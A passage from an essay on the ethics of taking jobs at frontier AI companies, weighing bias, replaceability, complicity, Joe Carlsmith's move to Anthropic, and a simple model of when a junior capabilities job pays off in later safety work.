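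Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues found a similar effect of timing in *Bribing the Self* (2020). They asked people to recommend one of two investments to someone else and paid them for recommending a particular one. Advisers were more likely to recommend that one if they learned about the payment before comparing the investments than if they learned about it afterwards.

A graduate who starts reading about the dangers of AI companies after she gets an offer from one is like the students who knew their roles first. The experiments are a good reason to expect a higher f from people who already have an offer than from people who are thinking about applying, but they don't show how much higher. The students were bargaining over small sums in a single session, while a graduate can take weeks and ask other people for advice. But she may also have a fortune at stake, and if she accepts,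 she will spend years among people with the same stake.

A survey that asked applicants about the risks before they received an offer and again a year later could give a much better estimate of f for AI staff. It would have to include people who had since left. Comparing people who barely got a job with people who narrowly missed one would help to separate drift from the kind of person who applies.

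Until someone does this, the choice depends mostly on how much harm the job could do. If a bad job is about as harmful as a good one is beneficial, a fairly biased person could keep f below 39 percent and do better than by refusing everything. Typical applicants seem much less likely to keep it below 8 percent, particularly when the job pays well and takes months to understand. The case for a rule is therefore strongest for jobs that could do several times more harm than good, such as finding cheaper ways to train the largest models. It is weaker for small research projects that mix safety and capabilities, because their harm is limited and more of them are probably good.

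### The people who make the rules

Rules can be biased too, because the people who write them have friends, employers and funders. Ngo wrote in a forum comment that Anthropic is now implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. He also mentioned a claim, which he said he hadn't tried to check, that most of the movement's talent works there. If he is even partly right, advisers in the movement would find it awkward to write a rule against taking jobs at Anthropic, and any exception they made for "trusted companies" might conveniently include it. 80,000 Hours at least discloses its own connection, so readers can allow for it.

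People who favour strict rules may also have personal motives for their view. In one forum exchange, a commenter suspected that most people who expect ordinary deep learning research to solve alignment believe it because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs without guilt. The person arguing for that view had heard a similar charge against theorists, that they prefer a pleasant non-profit job to a harder, more competitive field. Neither charge shows who is right about alignment. Ngo also says in the Manifold interview that many rationalists, members of a movement for better reasoning that has strongly influenced AI safety, are biased against action. A strict norm may therefore partly reflect the temperament of the people who propose it.

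Even a biased rule-maker usually has an advantage over an applicant because they don't personally gain a salary and shares from a particular exception. Other people can also read and criticise a published rule, while an applicant's private reasoning may never get scrutiny.

But if the rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 people decide separately, each with a 20 percent chance of wrongly accepting a certain kind of job. About 200 of them will take it. If they all follow one adviser who has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it, most likely nobody takes the job, but all 1,000 might. The average is still 200. Correcting the mistake would require persuading only one adviser, but by then five times as many people could have made it.

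Rules about work on AGI bottlenecks are particularly likely to go out of date, because experts disagree about what the bottlenecks are. Ngo recalls that DeepMind did very little work on language while he was there, in the years up to 2020. Its leaders believed that an intelligent system needed to learn from experience in a physical or simulated world, so researchers built agents that moved around virtual environments. Careers advisers who had asked those leaders which work to forbid might have banned research on simulated agents and approved work on language models, which led to ChatGPT a few years later.

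An adviser who approves the wrong kind of work may see the results and change the rule. When a rule forbids useful work, the mistake is harder to discover, because nobody does the work and sees that it helps.

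## Is it wrong to take part if someone else would do the work?

Even an unbiased applicant may find that a job looks good mainly because the runner-up would do nearly the same work. She then has to decide whether that makes it all right to do the work herself. Bernard Williams invented a famous case of this kind for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart.

### George and the weapons laboratory

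George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. That is partly why the older man wants George to take the job.

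A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and he also objects to how obvious utilitarians find it. Utilitarians hold George responsible for anything he could have prevented, including the rival's research. Williams calls this idea negative responsibility. According to a handout on Williams from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, consequentialists see no important moral difference between doing something and letting it happen. Williams wants to keep the ordinary idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

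Williams's main argument is that utilitarianism would make George's actions depend on other people's aims instead of his own convictions. Suppose George is committed to opposing these weapons and has built part of his life around it. A utilitarian would ask him to set that commitment aside because a rival is keen on the weapons, and to take it up again if the rival lost interest. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense.

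Utilitarians can reply that George is being squeamish. He protects his integrity while somebody else develops more weapons, and the people those weapons kill won't care about his integrity. Williams admits that this accusation is unsettling, but he thinks it works only on someone who already sees his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings. George sees his reluctance as an expression of his belief that the work is wrong.

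Williams also thinks a utilitarian can't excuse George from taking the job by counting the guilt he would feel. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, the guilt is irrational by those standards, and a utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

Integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences, however. In Williams's other example, soldiers will shoot 20 prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, in which case the other 19 go free. Williams suspects that Jim should shoot. By shooting, Jim would certainly save people who are standing in front of him, whereas George would only slow down some research by taking the job. Most jobs at AI companies look more like George's, since the good they do is usually small, uncertain and years away.

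### What if one person makes no difference?

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined two excuses that people often treat as one. The first is that a person's contribution is too small to matter, and the second is that someone else would do the same thing anyway.

Glover answered the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter by imagining 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to acquit them. If it takes 100 such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. The excuse that someone else would do the work is harder to dismiss this way, because the harm would have happened anyway. Glover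 thought a consequentialist had to look at side effects, such as whether one refusal would encourage others.

Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to replace any of them. One of the four could instead save ten people elsewhere, alone. Her equal share of the rescue is 25 miners, but Parfit concludes that she should leave, because the fifth person will replace her and ten more people will live. He therefore treated replaceability as important when comparing outcomes.

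Parfit also thought it a mistake to assume that an act can't be wrong if it makes nobody worse off. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter has made a difference. He argued that each act is still wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This doesn't fit replaceable employees very well, because Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If willing applicants could replace every engineer, that group has to include some of the applicants, who haven't done anything yet.

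Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that consequentialists don't need to appeal to sets of acts. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, which is one chicken on average. That same year, Julia Nefsky objected that some harms have no trigger, because they grow so gradually that no single act makes anyone worse off. In 2019 Mark Budolfson added that even where triggers exist, a supply chain may have so much slack that one purchase has far less effect than the average effect per purchase.

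Nefsky's objection matters less for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, because such a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and an engineer can slightly change its probability without anyone noticing. Budolfson's objection matters more, because a company may absorb the loss of one applicant much as a supply chain absorbs one lost sale. The formula for one person's effect on AI progress already allows for this.

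The remaining effect is small, but Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high. On the earlier estimate, an average researcher whom nobody would replace brings AGI about two hours closer over five years. Suppose that losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. Those two hours would then cause nearly 20,000 deaths in expectation, or nearly 2,000 if others would have done nine-tenths of her work. The percentage point is invented, and the same arithmetic would also multiply any good she does. Still, she can't justify taking part on the grounds that two hours is negligible.

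### The case for taking the harmful job

MacAskill (2013) gives the fullest defence of replaceability as a moral argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer to donate much of her salary. Somebody else would have done the job and emitted at least as much carbon dioxide, so she makes nobody worse off, and her donations make other people better off. MacAskill argues that if the people most at risk from climate change understood this, they would ask her to take the job.

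A trader who speculates on wheat changes who gets hurt, even if she does no more harm overall than her replacement would. For this case, MacAskill relies on the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. People who accept that distinction may allow a pilot to bomb a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, if it ends a war early. Similarly, the trader's donations would have to do much more good than her trades do harm.

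AI is more like the petrochemical case, because an AI catastrophe could kill anyone. If the graduate would speed up AI less than the runner-up, and would also do some good with her salary or skills, everyone at risk would have reason to want her in the job.

But she would probably speed it up more than the next candidate would. 80,000 Hours points out that an offer is evidence that the applicant will do the work better, even though hiring is imperfect. In MacAskill's example, the doctor's extra skill saves one life a week, but a similar advantage in making dangerous AI cheaper to train would add to the danger. Replaceability would reduce the harm she does, but the job would still be harmful unless she did enough good in other ways. Williams avoided this problem by stipulating that George would be less zealous than his rival.

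80,000 Hours adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, in which case one more good applicant means more work gets done. The organisation had been giving replaceability less weight for years. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it advised readers that someone who fits a job well probably isn't very replaceable, and that anyone who claims otherwise should support the claim with a detailed analysis. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised comparing a person with just one replacement, because each refusal sets off a chain of replacements.

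MacAskill's best example of good work inside a bad organisation is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. People admire him for it, so working for an immoral organisation can't always be wrong. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than someone else would have. An engineer who deliberately worked inefficiently at an AI company would be deceiving her employer and would probably lose the job, along with the skills and reputation she took it to gain.

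MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but thinks few young people are in his position. Many have no settled commitment against the industry in question, and some have one that MacAskill considers mistaken. For example, a climate campaigner who loathes oil companies only because they harm the climate should reconsider if working for one would let her do more for the climate. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

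That argument works for people who care only about the result. Someone can also refuse to build a dangerous thing herself, whatever others build, without being mistaken about the facts. MacAskill himself excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing, however much the killer might donate. A person who thinks AGI has a serious chance of killing everyone may well see building it as closer to those careers than to drilling for oil.

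Looking at one career at a time can also hide what an industry does as a whole. In a reply to MacAskill, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog cites a man who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He says that the people in mortgage securitisation would have to give more to charity than they ever made to undo the harm they caused. Yet each of them could have passed MacAskill's test by comparing themselves with a replacement.

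80,000 Hours now sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway. It urges people who want a slightly harmful job for the career capital to try hard to build the same skills elsewhere. It does not rule out harmful jobs entirely, and says it has no final guidance beyond thinking carefully and talking to other people. In a separate article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?*, the organisation's cofounders, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, are stricter about seriously harmful jobs. They advise against them in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

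### Doing harm, contributing to it and risking it

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus and releases it. The terrorist does harm, and the engineer who made the model cheaper to train contributes to it, but the terrorist's decision comes between her work and the deaths. When she accepts the job, she is only risking harm, because nobody knows whether such an attack will happen. If the model itself escapes control and kills people, there may be no wrongdoer between her and the victims, though thousands of colleagues, managers and investors will also have contributed.

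Moral rules against doing harm are usually stricter than rules against contributing to it or risking it. The graduate therefore can't rely on a rule against killing to decide whether to join the training team. She needs a view about complicity, meaning responsibility for taking part in what others do.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz takes the demanding view that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for the harm the group does, whatever difference their own part made. He discusses the thousands of airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown, but each was helping to burn it. On this view, the graduate is accountable for any harm the project does, even though the runner-up would have taken her place.

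Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the main wrong is, how much a person's contribution could matter to it, how freely and knowingly she contributes, and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. By these criteria, a security specialist who wants to stop thieves from copying a model would be much less complicit than a fundraiser who wants the company to reach AGI first. Even the specialist may be somewhat complicit, but the good she does could justify her contribution.

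On both accounts, the graduate can be complicit only if the AI company is doing something wrong. People can wrong others just by exposing them to danger, as a drunk driver does even if he gets home without hitting anyone. So AI companies could be doing wrong even though they don't intend a catastrophe and may never cause one. Sober driving is dangerous too, but most people accept it because the risk is small and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A critic of AI companies can argue that the risk they impose is far larger and that the public never agreed to it. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million would probably compare the graduate's work to sober driving.

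It is hard to say where complicity ends. Andy Matuschak, a software designer, long regarded AI risk as someone else's problem, until he started having ideas for systems that use language models. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) wonders whether he should refrain from building them, or even from talking publicly about what the models could do. He reaches no conclusion, but he sees that refusing might mean more or less giving up his career. His case differs from the graduate's because no runner-up would have the same ideas if he held back. If he is obliged to stop, a great many people who have never applied to an AI company might be too.

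### Why Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, before moving to Anthropic. One reply to the move was "Sellout". He has a doctorate in philosophy and, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, works on the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. The constitution describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

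In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith concedes most of what a critic might argue. He thinks AI has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could be the company that causes this. He doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, or that the technology's medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. He also doesn't think a private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic do what it is doing.

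The only justification Carlsmith finds viable for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it otherwise. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. He knows that people abuse this argument, and gives the example of someone who says others will build superintelligence anyway and just wants "to be part of the action".

He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. The work suited his background, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he expected to learn a lot inside one. He takes seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions may achieve little. He answers that an obedient model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, as King Midas was ruined by getting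 what he wished for, and that many unclear cases lie between obedience and outright disobedience.

Carlsmith then considers whether it is wrong to work for a company that does more harm than good. He tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because it can study the strongest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and because he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. But he notes that without Anthropic, its staff would be doing something else, possibly something better, and he is wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cost it a lot of money.

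In any case, he doesn't think the answer settles whether he should work there. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job can do good anyway. He thinks Hubinger and another Anthropic safety researcher, Ethan Perez, are right to be there, and he would think the same of some people at worse institutions. He calls this an intuition and doesn't try to prove it. Kutz would still ask whether those people are taking part in a wrong, which the good they do wouldn't settle.

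The objection also has a collective version. If every company races because the others will, they all end up in more danger than if they had all stopped, so perhaps Anthropic should do what it wants every company to do. Carlsmith replies that some competitors intend to race regardless, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of any shared restraint. That is a reasonable answer about rival companies, but it works less well for worried applicants, who read the same essays and often reason alike. If many of them would refuse for the same reasons he would, his choice is closer to choosing a policy for all of them.

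He addresses several other objections more briefly. Critics say Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and he accepts that he is making this worse. To protect his freedom to write, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for what he publishes about his work there. He wrote the essay partly so that nobody would think he endorses everything Anthropic does because he took the job.

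One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the essay read as a complete case for refusing the job, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify something he knew was wrong. Another replied that he might simply weigh the arguments differently. The first commenter's better point was that Carlsmith could have worked instead as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator for a treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith does argue that the world needs safety research as well as restraint, since a pause is mostly useful for the research people do during it. But he chose not to explain why the job at Anthropic was better than his other options, so readers can't check that comparison, even though he says much of his uncertainty depends on it.

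In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares when he might one day have to judge a model too dangerous to release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to give them up if he later thought he should. An Anthropic employee said that shares affected their own judgement far less than colleagues and status did. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the experiments on bargaining and investment advice support that point.

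Readers on both forums also asked when Anthropic should leave the race. Carlsmith thinks that time may come, and wishes he were more confident that the company would then stop. The pledge that Anthropic has since dropped would have been one reason for confidence. One commenter quoted Holden Karnofsky, who said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part in a powerful AI that showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases he would ask what a pause could accomplish. But a pause may never accomplish much while others keep racing, so anyone who joins on these terms should decide beforehand what would make them leave.

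### Which moral views support a blanket norm?

If the graduate is confident that taking the job would do more good than harm, a consequentialist who judges each act separately would tell her to accept. A rule consequentialist might not, if a general rule against taking such jobs would have better results.

Williams's argument gives her a reason to refuse if opposing dangerous AI is one of her deepest commitments, but it doesn't show that other people should refuse too. In his example, George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with weapons research, so an argument from George's integrity wouldn't give her a reason to turn down the job herself.

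The best support for a blanket norm combines a view of complicity like Kutz's with the claim that it is wrong to expose everyone to this danger without their consent. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to stay out of the whole project, even if someone else would gladly take the job or they would donate a lot of money. Carlsmith accepts something close to the claim about danger, but not the view of complicity. Applied strictly, the combination could also rule out safety jobs, if the people in them are helping the company build AGI. Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity would allow many of those jobs, because it takes account of the person's purpose and the good she does.

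Kantians can reach a similar norm by asking what would happen if everyone acted on the same reasoning. If every engineer reasoned that someone else would do the work, nobody would refuse, however dangerous the work was.

Many people who accept strict moral rules still allow exceptions to prevent a disaster, as Williams seems to do for Jim. Such exceptions are awkward for a norm against taking jobs that could speed up AI, because an applicant can claim that her job will help to prevent human extinction. But Jim could see the prisoners and knew what would happen if he refused. A blanket norm can include an exception for someone with that kind of evidence and still rule out these jobs for nearly everyone who merely hopes to help.

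## Should early-career people be allowed more risk?

Several people who consider capabilities work harmful still make an exception for those early in their careers. They reason that junior people add little to AI progress, so they do little harm. They also argue that junior people have the most to learn and the most time to use what they learn, and can do enough good to outweigh the harm if they later move to safety work. The exception is justified only if all of these claims hold. A graduate who learns a lot at an AI company but never moves to safety work has done a little harm and none of the good that was meant to outweigh it.

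### Who makes the exception, and for whom

Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey is the most permissive, saying that someone early in their career who can get into an AI company "should probably go for it" if they think the job would suit and interest them more than the alternatives. The expert thinks this holds even on many views that capabilities work is quite harmful, because the skills a junior person gains probably do more good than their work does harm. The advice is mainly about technical jobs. Expert 1 also suggests asking about the safety team first, and expects that people can often steer a capabilities job towards safety projects.

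Expert 1 would probably change this advice if convinced that speeding up AI is extremely bad, especially if a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good. Many people on the strict side believe this, so they can accept everything Expert 1 says about junior staff and still tell the graduate to refuse the job.

Expert 4 would favour the job if the person took precautions against value drift, and oppose it otherwise. Expert 4 also thinks that planning to lobby colleagues for more safety work is a good reason to take the job only if the person is very senior.

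Expert 6 makes an exception for students, telling them "Don't sweat it" because the vast majority of student projects matter very little. The expert thinks students should probably choose the project that will teach them the most, though an alignment project is more likely to teach them about alignment. But Expert 6's advice against working on AGI bottlenecks just to learn applies to students too. The expert doesn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work, so the advice doesn't rule out a master's project training a small network to spot diseased crops. It does apply to a graduate with an offer to make large models cheaper to train.

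### Critch's worry about pretending

The exception in *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* is also narrower than it looks. Critch wants very junior researchers to build their skills at a good graduate school, and to do so only until they can contribute to safety.

Critch discourages everyone else because he fears they will start pretending, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with people who are "concerned about safety" while hardly anyone did anything about it, and everybody would feel safer than they should. He isn't worried about the more usual objections, that these people will speed up AI slightly or that they will fail to change a company's culture and lose heart.

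Critch had seen this happen in other fields. Some environmentalists tell themselves they are working on climate change while they study the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree. When he asks how the research will help, they say it seems relevant somehow, or that it might help with one thing that might help with another. Some political scientists who worry about nuclear war work on a minor extension of a voting theorem that they don't expect anyone to use. He contrasts them with climate scientists who seem to have estimated their own chances of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon dioxide from the air. He doesn't mind if society pays for obscure research, as long as nobody calls it climate work.

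Critch thinks very junior people should be in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode, choosing projects to learn about safety rather than to help the field. Filling gaps in their own understanding is enough to justify their earliest results. Once they can make real contributions, they should start thinking about the effects of what they produce.

Critch also distinguishes between general advice and advice for one person. He considers "do AI yourself, so you're around to help make it safe" terrible general advice because it suggests that a dangerous technology becomes safer when a good person is near it. This advice may even lead people to found competing companies in new places so they can be near the technology there. But he says he doesn't want to discourage an individual who worries about AI from going into capabilities research.

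Critch's argument gives junior people a good reason to be honest about why they take a job, but it does little to show how much harm the job does, because he set that question aside. That was easier to do in 2018, when most people learning AI research were at universities and far from anything like AGI. A graduate who joins a frontier company's training team today can honestly say she is there to learn, but her work will still help make models cheaper to train.

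### Does one student matter?

In a 2022 forum thread, the user 307th described a prospective doctoral student who worried that the degree might involve capabilities research. Somebody had advised the student to at least make sure the research wasn't important. 307th thought this was bad advice because people gain the most from thinking deeply about AI early in their careers, when they are also least likely to bring AGI closer. 307th thought that if a bright doctoral candidate dropped out of AI research, the delay to AGI would be "about zero".

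307th was partly speaking from experience. While learning about deep learning, 307th kept having ideas for improving it and trying them out. Usually they didn't work, someone had already thought of them, or the problem was more complicated than it looked, but 307th learned a great deal from trying. A student who avoided testing such ideas for fear of speeding up AI would understand the subject much less well. The student would also be more afraid of imminent AGI, because an untested idea can easily look like a breakthrough.

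One commenter agreed that people should try out their ideas but strongly objected to the "about zero" argument. Most people's effect on alignment is also about zero, the commenter argued, so by the same reasoning they shouldn't bother with safety research. People can still choose the size and direction of their effect, however small it is. The commenter wanted students to weigh what they could expect to gain from a doctorate against the harm it might do, and to compare different kinds of doctorate in the same way.

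307th had recommended trying to set a record on a standard set of Atari games instead of just reading about earlier attempts. The commenter also thought this left out other options for a student, such as reproducing published results and testing how well they hold up. But the commenter didn't think Atari records mattered much for the most advanced AI, so the two mostly agreed on that example.

The commenter has the better argument, though 307th may well be right about most doctorates. By the earlier estimate, an average researcher brings AGI about two hours closer over five years, and a student with few chips probably does less than that. Even an effect this small needs a justification, but expecting to do useful safety research later is easily enough.

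A few students have had a very large effect on AI. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students in Toronto when they built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. This image-recognition system set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Two years later, doctoral students Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, which became one of the most widely used optimizers for training neural networks. Better optimizers are one of Expert 6's own examples of AGI-bottleneck work.

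These cases don't show that students do much harm on average. Suppose one doctoral student in 10,000 makes a discovery that brings AGI three months closer, and the others have no effect at all. On average, each student then brings AGI about 13 minutes closer. All of the harm in this example comes from one discovery, so a norm for students should focus on what they do when they find something important.

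Both 307th and the commenter suggested that a student who makes a worrying discovery can simply not publish it. The commenter recommended putting it in a filing cabinet and walking away. That would prevent much of the harm, and students would still learn just as much, but they may find it hard to do. A student who discovers a much better optimizer probably has the best paper of her career, and her supervisor and co-authors may also object to withholding it. The commenter saw part of this problem, and advised people who must publish to advance not to seek out work on the critical path to AGI.

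A junior employee is in a worse position than a student. Her employer pays her to find improvements and can use them without publishing anything. To withhold a discovery, she would have to hide it from colleagues who can see her experiments. The case for leaving students alone therefore doesn't automatically extend to people in their first job at a frontier company.

### Is a frontier company the best place to learn?

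The case for the exception also depends on the learning being very valuable, and 80,000 Hours thinks it often is. It ranks frontier AI companies among the best places to learn about AI, since they build the most advanced models and employ many of the people who will shape the technology. They are also fast-growing and high-performing, and such organisations tend to teach newcomers a lot about getting things done. For people just starting out, career capital can matter even more than the direct effects of their work.

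Some opponents of working at these companies reply that the people who could get such a job don't need it, because competition for research jobs there is so fierce that anyone who gets one can probably already do good research elsewhere. They also describe the companies as poor places to train, with chaotic teams, high turnover and little direct mentorship.

The point about hiring is persuasive for researchers with strong publications, but less so for engineers who have just graduated. A company may hire them for their promise, even if they have never trained a model on more than a few chips. Even an excellent researcher could learn things at a frontier company that outsiders can't, such as how an unreleased model behaves or how managers decide it is ready. Still, anyone good enough to be hired probably has other offers, so they can't justify the job as the only way into the field.

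Researchers also disagree about how much of what people learn in capabilities work is useful for safety. One thinks that, for people who choose their job carefully, moving to safety is no harder than moving from image research to language research. Another, who had done both image and language research as an undergraduate, found that very little carried over except general skills such as programming, debugging and handling data. Capabilities work does give beginners quick feedback, because they can see whether a model got better. Safety researchers often have to work without such feedback, which is harder, and someone who has only done capabilities research may not have practised it. These observations are consistent if people learn the general skills first. The graduate would then learn most of what she needs fairly quickly, and could learn much of it in a less dangerous job.

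Many jobs at frontier companies wouldn't teach her these skills. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling products and getting customers to use them, were increasing fast. A junior salesperson mostly learns about business, so Expert 1's argument from skills hardly applies to her.

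Safety fellowships offer a more direct route. MATS pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, who supervise their projects. ARENA, a shorter course, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. One researcher thinks a relatively harmless capabilities job is the best choice for most worried junior people who want technical work, but still ranks a place at MATS or a safety job in industry above it. Most applicants can't get either, because there are too few mentors and funding for independent research is hard to find.

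Most juniors who fail to get a fellowship will also fail to get into a frontier company, so they will be choosing among more ordinary jobs, which are much easier to defend. The researcher who recommends capabilities work prefers jobs that apply AI over jobs that build AGI. Expert 11 thinks work on rudimentary capabilities at a small company is probably fine if it doesn't advance the state of the art. Even Expert 5's strict rule allows such a job if the company keeps its research closed. Another suggestion is to spend three or four days a week in a normal job and the rest on safety.

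Some people don't need a technical apprenticeship. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours says many organisations working on AI risk have trouble finding people for operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. They also need people in communications, policy and government. Todd thinks people can often move into these roles within a couple of months, even with no background in AI. Someone who would be happy in such a role gains little by first spending two years making models cheaper to train.

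### Will the skills go into safety?

The claim about later safety work is the hardest to check. Value drift, promotion and high pay can keep people from leaving. Those who do try to leave may have fewer options. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former company staff, especially those who still own shares. A confidentiality agreement could also prevent the graduate from using the most valuable things she has learned.

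The best evidence would come from following everyone who took a junior capabilities job intending to move to safety, including those who stayed in capabilities. Asking safety researchers about their past jobs would overstate how often people make the move, because it would miss those who never left. Expert 1's ideal is an alignment researcher who has spent time both inside and outside AI companies, but we can't learn from examples of such people how many others set out to do the same and gave up.

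A norm for junior people also applies to a whole cohort, and each person's chance of moving to safety may fall as the cohort grows. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 average researchers bring AGI between nine days and 12 weeks closer. If safety organisations can hire only 200 of them afterwards, at most a fifth will make the move, even if they all intended to. The others could look for useful work in government or start their own organisations, but many would probably stay in capabilities. An adviser therefore has to consider how much room there is in safety before recommending the same apprenticeship to everyone, while an individual can consider her own chance of being one of the 200.

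### How long the learning takes to pay off

A simple model shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose the graduate spends two years on the training team and does harm h each year. With probability p, she then moves to safety work, where her new skills let her do an extra 3h of good every year until AGI arrives. Otherwise, she takes an unrelated job and does no more harm. Assume also that if she hadn't joined the training team, she would have done neither good nor harm in those two years.

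She has done 2h of harm by the time she leaves, and can expect to do 3hp of good in each later year. If AGI is T years away when she starts, the job does more good than harm when

3hp × (T − 2) > 2h

which means that T must be greater than 2 + 2/(3p). With a 50 percent chance of moving to safety, she needs AGI to be at least 3.3 years away. With a 20 percent chance, she needs about 5.3 years.

The result also depends on the ratio of good to harm, and 3h is only an assumption. The researcher who recommends capabilities jobs for juniors would use a higher figure. That researcher estimates that about ten times as many people work on capabilities as on alignment, so one more person matters a tenth as much in capabilities. A year of capabilities work followed by a year of alignment work would then do only 10 percent less good than the alignment year alone. This assumes that 1 percent more capabilities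 progress does as much harm as 1 percent more alignment progress does good. If it did ten times as much harm, a year of each would do equal good and harm. The table shows how far away AGI has to be in each case.

| Chance of moving to safety | Good of h a year | Good of 3h a year | Good of 10h a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 percent | 6 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
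| 20 percent | 12 years | 5.3 years | 3 years |

Several of these periods are uncomfortably long given recent forecasts. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd said that some of the forecasters with the best records gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be automated that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2028. Someone who joined a training team in October 2026 and stayed for two years would leave about three months before that date. If she did 3h of good a year after moving, she would break even in early 2030 with a 50 percent chance of moving, and in early 2032 with a 20 percent chance.

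But she should also consider how much good she could do if AGI came late, rather than only comparing the break-even point with the most likely date. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that her safety work becomes useless at the end of 2028, and a 40 percent chance that it stays useful until ten years after she starts. If she has a 50 percent chance of moving to safety, she does about 1.6h more harm than good in the first case and 10h more good than harm in the second. On average, she does about 3h more good than harm. With a 20 percent chance of moving, the average is almost exactly zero.

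A year of lost time may matter more when few years are left. If her harm is twice as large in the short-timeline case, the average falls to about 1.8h with a 50 percent chance of moving to safety work, and to about −1.2h with a 20 percent chance. So short timelines don't rule out a junior capabilities job, but they make one harder to justify for someone who may never move to safety work.

Nobody knows whether safety work would become useless once AI could do research. People who think safety researchers need powerful systems to study expect the work to be most valuable around then, and humans might also have to supervise AI systems that nobody fully trusts. If the last year before AGI is worth three ordinary years, the graduate with a 20 percent chance of moving breaks even after 3.3 years instead of 5.3.

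The model also overstates the job's value by comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose she could instead spend the two years at a university or a non-profit, do no harm, and gain skills worth an extra 2h a year. If she has a 50 percent chance of moving to safety from either place, the frontier job is worth only 0.5h a year more. It then takes four years of safety work to make up for the 2h of harm, so AGI has to be at least six years away. If her chance is 80 percent from the non-profit and still 50 percent from the frontier company, she can expect 1.6h a year from the non-profit and 1.5h from the company, so the company job never makes up for its harm.

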